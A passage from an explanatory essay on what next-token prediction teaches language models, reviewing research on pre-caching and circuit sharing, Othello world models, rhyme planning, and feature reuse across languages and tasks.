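where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, including *y* itself. With only three tokens and ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the true token would get 1/1.75, or 0.57. For the real vocabulary, the researchers sampled likely tokens from GPT-2 and weighted the answers to estimate the whole sum. By this measure people did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. The result is less reliable than the guessing game because the estimate depends heavily on people giving accurate probabilities, which they are bad at, and some players found the scoring hard to follow.

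The models that won these games were worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor must assign probabilities to all the plausible ones. To do this well, it must learn many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Some tokens also depend on knowledge so broad that perhaps no human could remember it all. According to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), the result may arise partly because models store more general knowledge than people do, and it leaves open whether next-token predictors are bad at planning.

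The experiments therefore support the modest claim that even small models hold a wider range of information useful for prediction than one person does. They also support Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and writing. But they make it harder to infer that a model is capable from the difficulty of its task. A network with 125 million weights beat every player, though it couldn't do most of what the players could. A model can far outperform people at this task by predicting the many tokens that depend on common phrases, formatting and names, long before it can predict the few that require a theory of a disease.

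### Objections and replies

Text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a doctor's notes omit much of what the doctor saw. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* answers this objection with the example of an interview. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the transcript records only the question and the answer. If the answer is new, a model that predicts it accurately must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The missing thoughts still affect the loss because they determine the words that come next.

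That reply works only for thoughts that affect some text. If two ways of thinking lead to the same words, the loss favours neither, and a model might reach the professor's answer by a route no physicist would take. The argument also shows only what a model would be able to do if it reliably predicted new answers, not whether any model does.

A more serious objection is that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model can learn it. Even if it can, training may not teach it to handle rare, difficult cases, because they have little effect on the average loss. In the example with the primes, learning to factor lowers the loss on one token by 2.35. If one token in a million were like this, the average loss would fall by 0.00000235. An improvement of 0.001 on every token would lower the average loss by over 400 times as much, so a model of limited size might do better to use its weights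 for that.

In later reviews of Yudkowsky's post, readers disagreed about how much it had claimed. One defended it as an argument that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, since a model as able as the best author in its training data could still lower its loss by getting better. Another accepted this but objected to the comparison with being human, which has no ceiling either, because people can always get better at prediction and at achieving their goals. The first reading is narrower and stronger. It rebuts the claim that human text sets an upper limit, but it gives no evidence that a particular model has surpassed the people who wrote its training data. AGI Friday likewise concludes only that there is no clear ceiling, not that models are smarter than people.

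A third problem is that a model pools its authors' mistakes along with their knowledge. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same error, and nothing in the context separates them from the rest, the model minimizes its loss by giving that error a probability of 0.7. Farrell and colleagues point out that models tend to be more accurate in situations common in their training data than in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. Farrell and Shalizi add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with a rare or new case.

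Yudkowsky's point about errors is a partial answer. Context usually gives some clue, because people writing in a medical journal make different mistakes from people posting on a gossip forum. A model that predicts both well may need to represent the right answer, the popular wrong one, and which kind of writer gives which. Records can also contradict what their authors believe. For example, doctors with a mistaken theory of a disease may still accurately record who developed a fever. But when everyone shares an error and no text contains evidence against it, correcting the error wouldn't improve a model's predictions. Farrell and colleagues suggest having several models with different perspectives debate one another, although this wouldn't help if they had all learned the same mistake.

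### Whether a model can go beyond what people wrote

In both versions, a model draws on more knowledge than any one author had, but they differ on whether it can go beyond what its authors wrote. Chollet thinks it can reach only the points between the things they wrote. Farrell and colleagues are fairly hopeful that models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human", such as connections between distant fields, but they expect people to find these by using models as maps. Shalizi is more doubtful in his own post. He writes that markets and scientific disciplines do things no individual mind could, but that if large models do too, he has no idea what those things might be. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the authors' abilities should limit what a model can do.

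The number 4897 is only six more than 4891, but its prime factors, 59 and 83, are not factors of 4891. Knowing how to factor one number doesn't help with the other, so a system that could only blend known examples would fail, and it would need a procedure instead. Yudkowsky argues that the training loss rewards such a procedure whether or not anyone has described it. Chollet's vector programs can also be procedures, but The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* summarises his view as being that models mine them from human-generated data. It is unclear where a model would get a procedure that no text described or demonstrated.

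The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's version would be a base model that had learned to do something its training text never explained or showed how to do. Factoring small numbers isn't enough, because many textbooks explain how to do it. Scoring higher than all of its authors isn't enough either, because a model could do that by averaging out their separate mistakes. Joining two facts that no author had put together would be better evidence, though Chollet could still describe this as finding a point between them.

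## Why training on the next token produces features the next token does not need

Researchers have found models that keep track of things with no bearing on the next token, such as pieces on a game board that don't affect which moves are legal. This contradicts a strict version of the deflationary view, which holds that a model's activations at each token contain only what helps to predict the next one. Training seems to guarantee that they would, because the loss at each position measures only that prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how the extra features arise in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

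A feature has been called useless at some point in a text if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it. "Unneeded" is perhaps a better word, because a feature that makes no difference at one token may be essential at another. In a school quiz about Berlin, for example, the quiz format isn't needed to predict the full stop at the end of one line, but it helps to predict the question on the next.

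### Three ways the loss can shape a feature

Developers adjust a model's weights using the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on all its predictions. Rofin and colleagues pick the activation vector at one position and layer, and divide the gradient into three parts according to how each part relates to that vector.

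In direct learning, the vector affects the prediction of the next token, and the loss on that prediction trains the weights that produced the vector. In pre-caching, a term introduced in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), later positions read the vector through attention, so the losses on later predictions also train those weights. In circuit sharing, weights that learn to compute a feature where it is useful tend to compute it elsewhere too, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The loss doesn't pass through the vector in this case.

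To separate the parts, the researchers calculate each gradient twice. The second time, they treat the chosen vector as a constant, so that no training signal can pass through it. Let *L*ⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, let ∇*L*ⱼ be its gradient, and let ∇*L*ⱼ* be the gradient with the vector held constant. For a vector at position *i*:

direct = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ*), summed over all later positions *j* > *i*

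shared = Σ ∇*L*ⱼ*, summed over all positions *j*

Earlier positions can't use information from later ones, so holding the vector constant doesn't change their losses. Adding the three parts cancels every term with an asterisk and leaves the sum of ∇*L*ⱼ over all positions, which is the ordinary gradient.

A model with one weight illustrates how the gradient splits into direct, pre-caching and circuit-sharing parts. Suppose the weight is 1 and multiplies each input, so inputs of 2 and 3 give internal values of 2 and 3. The answer at the first position is random, and the model's prediction there ignores the internal value, so the direct part is zero. At the second position, the model adds both internal values and gets 5, but the correct answer is 7. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the sum is 5 − 7 = −2. The gradient through the first internal value is −2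 × 2 = −4, which is the pre-caching part. The gradient through the second is −2 × 3 = −6, which is the circuit-sharing part with respect to the first position. The total gradient is −10, so training raises the weight. This also raises the first internal value, even though the first prediction doesn't use it.

All three parts come from predicting some token in the text. The account therefore explains how a model can learn features that it doesn't need to predict the next token, but it gives no reason to expect features that don't help predict any token.

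### The Majority task

Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on a task they call Majority. Each sequence starts with ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of three. The next ten tokens are all copies of the most frequent token in the first ten, or are drawn from the tied tokens if there is a tie. For example, if the first half is B A A C A B A C A B, then A appears five times, B three times and C twice, so the second half is ten A's.

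The feature of interest is "the most frequent token so far". After B A A C, its value is A. The fifth token is random, so the best possible prediction gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10, and knowing the most frequent token can't improve on this. The feature isn't needed until the tenth token, when it determines what comes next.

The team trained two-layer transformers on the task in four ways. To prevent pre-caching, they used what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, which stops the loss at each position from sending gradient to the activations at earlier positions. The model can still read those activations, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens. To prevent circuit sharing, the team used one set of weights for the first half of the sequence and another for the second. They also trained models with both restrictions and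 with neither.

Linear probes recovered the running majority from the first half least reliably when both routes were blocked, and removing either block made recovery more reliable. In an ordinary model, the feature came mostly from circuit sharing during the first half. The weights that count tokens at the tenth position also run at the fourth, so they compute a running majority there even though it isn't needed. This pattern reversed at the tenth position, where the feature first helps predict the next token.

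A variant of the Majority task needs pre-caching. The second half of each sequence repeats the token that most often followed an A in the random first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks every token that follows an A and its second layer attends to the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token in the first half, so it is useful only later. Models with pre-caching predicted the first token of the second half correctly at least 99% of the time, compared with 76% for models without it. On Majority itself, where one attention layer is enough, all four kinds of model scored at least 96%.

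Wu and colleagues had already found that a model will compute information it may never use. In their task, each input is a random number, and the correct output is usually that number, but occasionally it is the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten inputs. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its input arrives and add them up later if required. The ordinary model did this even when the sum was required only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines went unused. Myopic models performed far worse on the task.

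### The Othello board

The best-known example of an apparently unneeded feature comes from Othello, a board game in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The model received only the names of the squares that players chose, not the board. But small non-linear networks trained on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's moves could change to match.

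Linear probes did poorly in that study, which seemed to count against the idea that features are directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The players alternate, and the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes succeeded. They also edited the model's activations along these directions to change discs, and the model predicted moves that had become legal on the edited board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work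 with seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also concluded that models can learn the board from lists of moves.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use this knowledge consistently. When two routes through a city end at the same intersection, the same onward routes are possible from both, so a model that knows the map should accept the same continuations after either. One model trained on random walks through a street map scored 100% on this test when it covered only the next step, but 50% when it covered continuations of every relevant length. The next step is a weak test because different intersections may offer the same turns. In Othello, a model trained on synthetic games recovered the true rules and board, while one trained on championship games didn't.

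*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a different test, based on how a trained model generalises to new tasks. For a game like Othello, the researchers assign every board a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and see what it predicts for other move sequences. They repeat this with many random assignments. If the model generalises according to the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers score both properties because a model that always answers 1 would get a perfect score for the first and zero for the second. In Othello, the models tended to treat two boards alike when both allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently.

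Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated solar systems. Each sequence gave the coordinates of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict where the planets would go, even in systems it hadn't seen. They compare this to the work of Kepler, who could predict orbits from geometric patterns. To find out whether the model had also learned something like Newton's law of gravity, they fine-tuned it on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, and when they searched for a formula that fitted them, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one part of the data to another.

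### Why the board is both present and fragile

Rofin and colleagues applied their method to a six-layer Othello model trained on random games. They call a square useful if flipping its disc to the other colour would change the set of legal moves. A disc deep inside a block of discs may not affect the next move, in which case its square is not useful, but the disc may still matter ten moves later.

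They measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to each square's feature over training. They first trained the model and fitted linear probes to find the final feature directions. They then retrained it from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, and measured how much each part of every update reduced the distance from the final feature. This distance is half the squared difference between the feature's current and final strengths. If a feature will end at strength 3 and is currently at 1, the distance is ½ × 2² = 2. If the pre-cached part of an update moves it to 1.1, the distance falls to about 1.8, and the reduction of about 0.2 is counted as pre-caching's contribution.

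The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part. A positive number means the part pushed the model towards its final feature.

| Part of the gradient | Squares the next move needs | Squares the next move does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

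For unneeded squares, the interval for the effect of direct learning includes zero, as the theory predicts. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both have positive effects, and circuit sharing has the larger estimate. This would explain why Li and colleagues could recover the whole board, including discs that didn't affect the next move. It also fits the one-layer result, because later positions can't use the layer's output in a one-layer model. Pre-caching therefore can't have trained that output, and any unneeded squares found there must come from circuit sharing.

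The same numbers help explain the fragility. Squares needed to predict the next move also benefit from direct learning, and their combined influence is clearly greater than that of other squares. Probes also read them more accurately at every layer, by a margin that grows with depth. The model therefore most strongly represents the parts of the board that determine the next legal moves, which fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that models treated different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. Researchers on both sides had found something real, because a probe can detect an unneeded square even if the model represents it too weakly to generalise from it.

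The evidence for this explanation is still thin. It comes from one training run and 16 central squares, checked at every fourth move, and the results varied a lot from position to position. Rofin and colleagues measured how features develop, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that strengthening the weak squares would fix that behaviour. The explanation also doesn't directly address why training on championship games gave worse results than training on synthetic ones. One possible reason is that any legal move can come next in a random game, so the model must work out all of them, while strong players never consider most legal moves.

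Rofin and colleagues' account may explain why the orbital model did so badly, though they didn't study planets. An Othello disc that doesn't affect the next move may affect a later one, so the loss on that later move rewards the model for tracking it. But a model may never need the force on a planet, because geometric patterns like Kepler's are enough to predict every position. If so, no part of the gradient would have rewarded the model for computing force, which would make the orbital test harder than the Othello test.

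### Stories and code

Games are a special case because their rules let us say exactly which features the next move needs. To study language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 (a perplexity of about 13) with ordinary training and 3.29 (about 27) with myopic training, which blocks pre-caching.

Features for simple grammar didn't depend on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech, and for grammatical roles such as subject and object, worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the ordinary model seems to have learned these features mainly because they help with the next token. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story. The model saw only 64-token excerpts, so it had to infer this position from the content. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to the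 feature than direct learning did.

Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect in a larger model. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 on web text, and its loss rose only from 3.28 to 3.40 when they blocked pre-caching. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the model without pre-caching still got about 94% of the benefit of context. Their explanation, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that features that help with the current prediction often help at later positions too, so a model leaves useful information behind without being trained to. For instance, knowing that a sentence is about a riverbank helps predict both the next word and later ones.

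They also checked whether preparing for later tokens makes the current prediction worse. They trained a second model only to predict the next token, and gave it the ordinary model's activations for all earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later tokens therefore made the ordinary model's current prediction only slightly worse.

It is unclear why the gap was 0.76 in one study and 0.12 in the other. The models differed in size, data and amount of training, and Rofin and colleagues trained theirs for only 1,000 steps. The difference in size makes the results harder to reconcile, because Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, across a range of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The TinyStories result therefore shows that pre-caching can matter a great deal in language, but it isn't a good estimate of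 how much it matters in general.

Retraining a large model to follow its gradients is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They took features from a sparse autoencoder (whether such features are real parts of a model is disputed), found tokens where each was strongly active, and removed it. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a feature with direction *w*, they calculate

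*Q*(*w*) = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the immediate prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later ones by a total of 0.1, *Q* is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. A high *Q* suggests that the feature mainly helps predict later tokens. *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence only near the end of training, and it leaves out circuit sharing.

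Most of the 14,565 features the researchers analysed had moderate values of *Q*, and the extremes were often related to code. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms, such as those in class and method definitions. This makes sense, because the opening of a definition constrains code many lines later. But the lowest value, 0.002, belonged to a feature for HTML and CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. The researchers also fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of *Q* for each of two groups. Its standard deviation was 1.63 for features related to code, maths or text structure and 1.23 for the rest, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides *Q* by about 5.1 in the first group and 3.4 in the second.

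The researchers suggest that formal text needs more pre-caching because a model has to keep track of nested structure. Steering supports this for features with high *Q*. Adding them made Gemma write more code and punctuation, while adding features with low *Q* had no such effect. Some of the extreme values may not be very informative, because the ratio becomes enormous whenever removing a feature barely changes the next token. Language models also wrote the feature descriptions and classified which ones counted as formal.

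### Planning a rhyme

None of this requires a model to choose a particular word in advance. In 2025, Anthropic gave the clearest example of a model doing that, with a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

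Interventions showed that Claude used these features. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

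Claude had been through post-training, so its planning might not come from next-token prediction. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with one to 32 billion weights, including base models, which have had no post-training. They took the difference between a model's average activations on lines from two rhyme families, such as lines ending in "sick" and "pain", and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. This reliably changed the rhyme in the second line. To check whether the earlier words in that line had changed too, they removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model complete the line. It often filled in a word that fitted the intended rhyme, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. Base models did this too, though instruction-tuned ones generally did it better.

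Changing the last word's activations may only change which word the model tries to rhyme with. The model could then look back at that word when choosing a rhyme, without storing a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by swapping in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, either at the last word or at the line break after it. In Gemma 3 27B, swapping the line break's activations at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swapping them had almost no effect, while swapping the last word's activations worked well. Maar and colleagues also found that intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

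Probes could still detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the Qwen and Llama models that made no apparent use of it there. Circuit sharing is a possible but untested explanation. The weights that retrieve the rhyme word near the end of a line also operate at the line break, where they could leave a copy of the information that no later position uses.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. Under this standard, a model plans only if it has a representation that makes it produce a particular later word and choose earlier words that suit that word. Qwen3 14B met this standard on short sentences. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated a feature for "accountant", which helped it choose "an" over "a". Switching such features off made the model less likely to choose "an". In couplets, Qwen models often identified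 a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

### Whether the evidence on planning conflicts

Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains why a model's activations contain information about tokens further ahead. They trained a linear map to predict, from Gemma 2 2B's activations at one token, which tokens would appear up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which sparse autoencoder features the map relied on. If models look ahead mostly by preparing information for later, the features with high *Q* should have mattered most. Instead, a feature's *Q* correlated negatively with its importance to the map at every distance, so features that affect the immediate prediction contributed more than those that mainly affect later ones. The researchers concluded that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

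This result is consistent with the rhyme experiments, because Rofin and colleagues averaged over thousands of features on ordinary text. A few features used to plan rhymes would hardly affect that average, and ordinary text rarely activates them. Ma and Rui found the same contrast within single models. On general text, their probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequencies, but they did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The studies also used different models. Gemma 2 2B is small, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with model size.

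Planning and breadcrumbs can also overlap. The "accountant" feature is a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it also helps predict the very next token, so *Q* could count it as a direct feature. The "rabbit" feature at Claude's line break is a stronger candidate for pre-caching, since it is hard to see how it would help predict "His". Rofin and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that most look-ahead in ordinary text is a by-product of predicting the next token, at least in a small model, but not the broader claim that language models don't plan. A direct test would train one model normally and another myopically on the same poems, then check whether both choose their rhymes before they start the line.

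## Whether one model reuses the same features across languages and tasks

The reuse claim is that a model answers an English question and its French translation with the same internal parts, and that a feature it learned from one kind of text helps it with very different tasks. Circuit sharing is not enough to show this. It explains why a model computes the same feature at many positions in a text, but a feature can be active almost everywhere and still serve a single purpose.

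### How to test for reuse

A component, such as a feature, a neuron or an attention head, counts as reused if it is active in two settings and if ablating it, or swapping it for another, changes what the model does in both. Activity alone is weak evidence of reuse, because a model can represent something that it doesn't use. Some components are also active on nearly every input. For example, many models have attention heads that attend mostly to the start of the text, whatever the text is about. Such a head is active on both poems and arithmetic problems, but this doesn't mean the model represents anything the two have in common.

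Ablation also needs a comparison with an unrelated task. Suppose that removing a component cuts a model's accuracy on antonyms from 95% to 40% in both English and French. The two languages may share a component for antonyms, or the model may need that component to work at all. If accuracy on addition also falls to 40%, the second explanation becomes more likely. Swapping gives better evidence because it tests for a particular wrong answer. If replacing the model's internal representation of "small" with that of "hot" makes it answer "cold" in English and "froid" in French, general damage can't explain the result.

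### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, complete the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

To find the parts involved, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of the model's feedforward layers instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. The researchers used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. The graph describes the transcoder and not Claude itself, so they then checked it by changing features inside Claude.

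In the early layers, features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent the size it describes. By the middle layers, features for "antonym" are active at the last position, and these are mostly the same in all three languages. They change what the attention heads attend to, which activates features for "say something large". Other features track which language the text is in, partly from the opening quotation mark. Together, the size and language features lead the model to output "large", "grand" or "大".

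The researchers then swapped one part at a time. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the size features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the original prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Claude therefore represents the operation, the word it applies to and the language at least partly separately, and can combine them.

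This is good evidence of reuse, although in the swaps the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times normal. Sharing was also less complete than activity alone suggests. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The shared "say large" features also push more directly towards English words, while other languages depend more on features specific to them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

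"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares paragraphs on many topics with Claude's French and Chinese translations of them, recording which features are active anywhere in each version. The overlap between two versions is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 1,000 features and 500 are the same, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, and those in the middle overlapped much more. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

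So larger models may share more between languages, but this comparison covers only two models and measures only activity. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages. It also reports that representations are nearly identical across languages and that the language is selected in later layers.

### From sums to citations

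Reuse of a feature is more surprising across texts that seem unrelated than across translations, which share the same meaning. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs and the reference lists of scientific papers.

One of the references was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which ends in 5. The prompt didn't ask for any addition, but when the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. The feature is a narrow heuristic like those Nikankin and colleagues found, but it passes the test for reuse in a setting far from arithmetic exercises.

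Language models can reuse features for countries as well as numbers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that rise and fall together. They found the same group for China whether the prompt asked for its capital or its currency. When they switched that group off and amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Swaps like this gave the expected answer 96% of the time for facts about ten countries, even though the test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups. Swapping the relation, so that the model answered a question about a capital with a language, worked 93% of the time.

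The method did much worse on verbs. Swapping one verb for another worked 48% of the time, but the method never made Gemma give a synonym, an antonym or a past tense instead of what the prompt asked for. Gemma answered all these questions correctly without intervention, so it has some way of producing antonyms. Either its mechanism isn't a compact group of features or the method missed it. Claude's neat antonym circuit may therefore not be typical of other models.

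### A proposed global workspace

If many tasks use the same concept, it would help to keep it in a form that many parts of the model can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Claude models have such a format. They take the term "global workspace" from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that specialised, unconscious processes do most of the brain's work, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it and the person can report it.

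They began by looking for what the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's final vector at that position and later ones, then averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂(final vector at position *t*′) / ∂(vector at this layer, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The researchers call the matrix *J* the Jacobian lens. Multiplying it by the matrix that produces the output scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. Averaging filters out directions that lead to the word only in one particular context. At any moment, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active in the middle layers. The researchers call the space of such small combinations of directions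 the J-space.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the strengths of two of them. If an activation has strength 4 along "France" and 0.5 along "China", and the directions are at right angles, the swap makes the strengths 0.5 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about France's capital, language and continent as if they were about China. Similar swaps changed intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answered 6 when the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". In a Chinese version of the "opposite of small" prompt, swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for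 "long".

The swap worked less reliably across a larger set of trials. The team tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap made the expected answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have been using another representation of it. The swap succeeded more often, 70% of the time, on 50 questions that required an unstated step, as in the spider example.

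To test whether a direction outside the J-space would have worked just as well, the researchers made a separate representation of each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into its J-space part, which held only 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they stopped it from influencing the J-space. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for reasoning with unstated concepts, even though most of what the model represents about each concept lies elsewhere.

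Claude doesn't use this common format for every task. When researchers gave it passages in Spanish and other languages, the name of the language appeared in the J-space in every task. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. Only some of the tasks depended on the name "Spanish", even though it was active in all of them, so counting active features would overstate how much the tasks rely on the same ones.

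The same division appears in Claude's count of the characters in a line, which it uses to decide where to break the line. While Claude was continuing a text, the count didn't appear in the J-space, and swapping the count there didn't move the line break. The count did appear there when someone asked for it, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use information for one routine purpose and still make it available for others when a question requires it.

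In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words Claude was about to write. Scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. With those directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 did worse on translation, summaries and analogies than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the strongest version of the ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell close to zero. Anthropic says Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which slightly overstates the result. Claude solved school maths problems much better when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

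The lens has only one direction per token, so it misses concepts that take several tokens to express. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so it is a shared format for only a small part of what the model does. The published experiments used Anthropic's models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model.

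In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result as a landmark, though they helped develop the theory it draws on. They point out that, unlike the brain's workspace, the J-space has no dedicated neurons and largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity. The reuse claim depends less on this resemblance to the brain than on whether the model uses the same vector for many tasks. They also note that the workspace already exists in the base model, before post-training gives it the assistant's point of view. If so, next-token prediction is enough to produce it.

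### Shared features in copying, rules and character

The workspace experiments mostly swapped facts and concepts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features that carry out an operation on whatever a prompt contains. They gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
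- giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words
- applying rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating words after seeing a few examples

They kept the sparse autoencoder features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of cases. Out of about 65,000 features, this left between 4 and 78 per task, depending on the kind of autoencoder.

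Some of these features recurred across tasks. With one kind of autoencoder, four of the five features for copying were also among the nine for labelling, an overlap of 0.40 (4 shared features out of 10 distinct ones). With another kind, the highest overlap between any two tasks was 0.13. None of the features were among those the researchers had selected for facts about which country a city is in.

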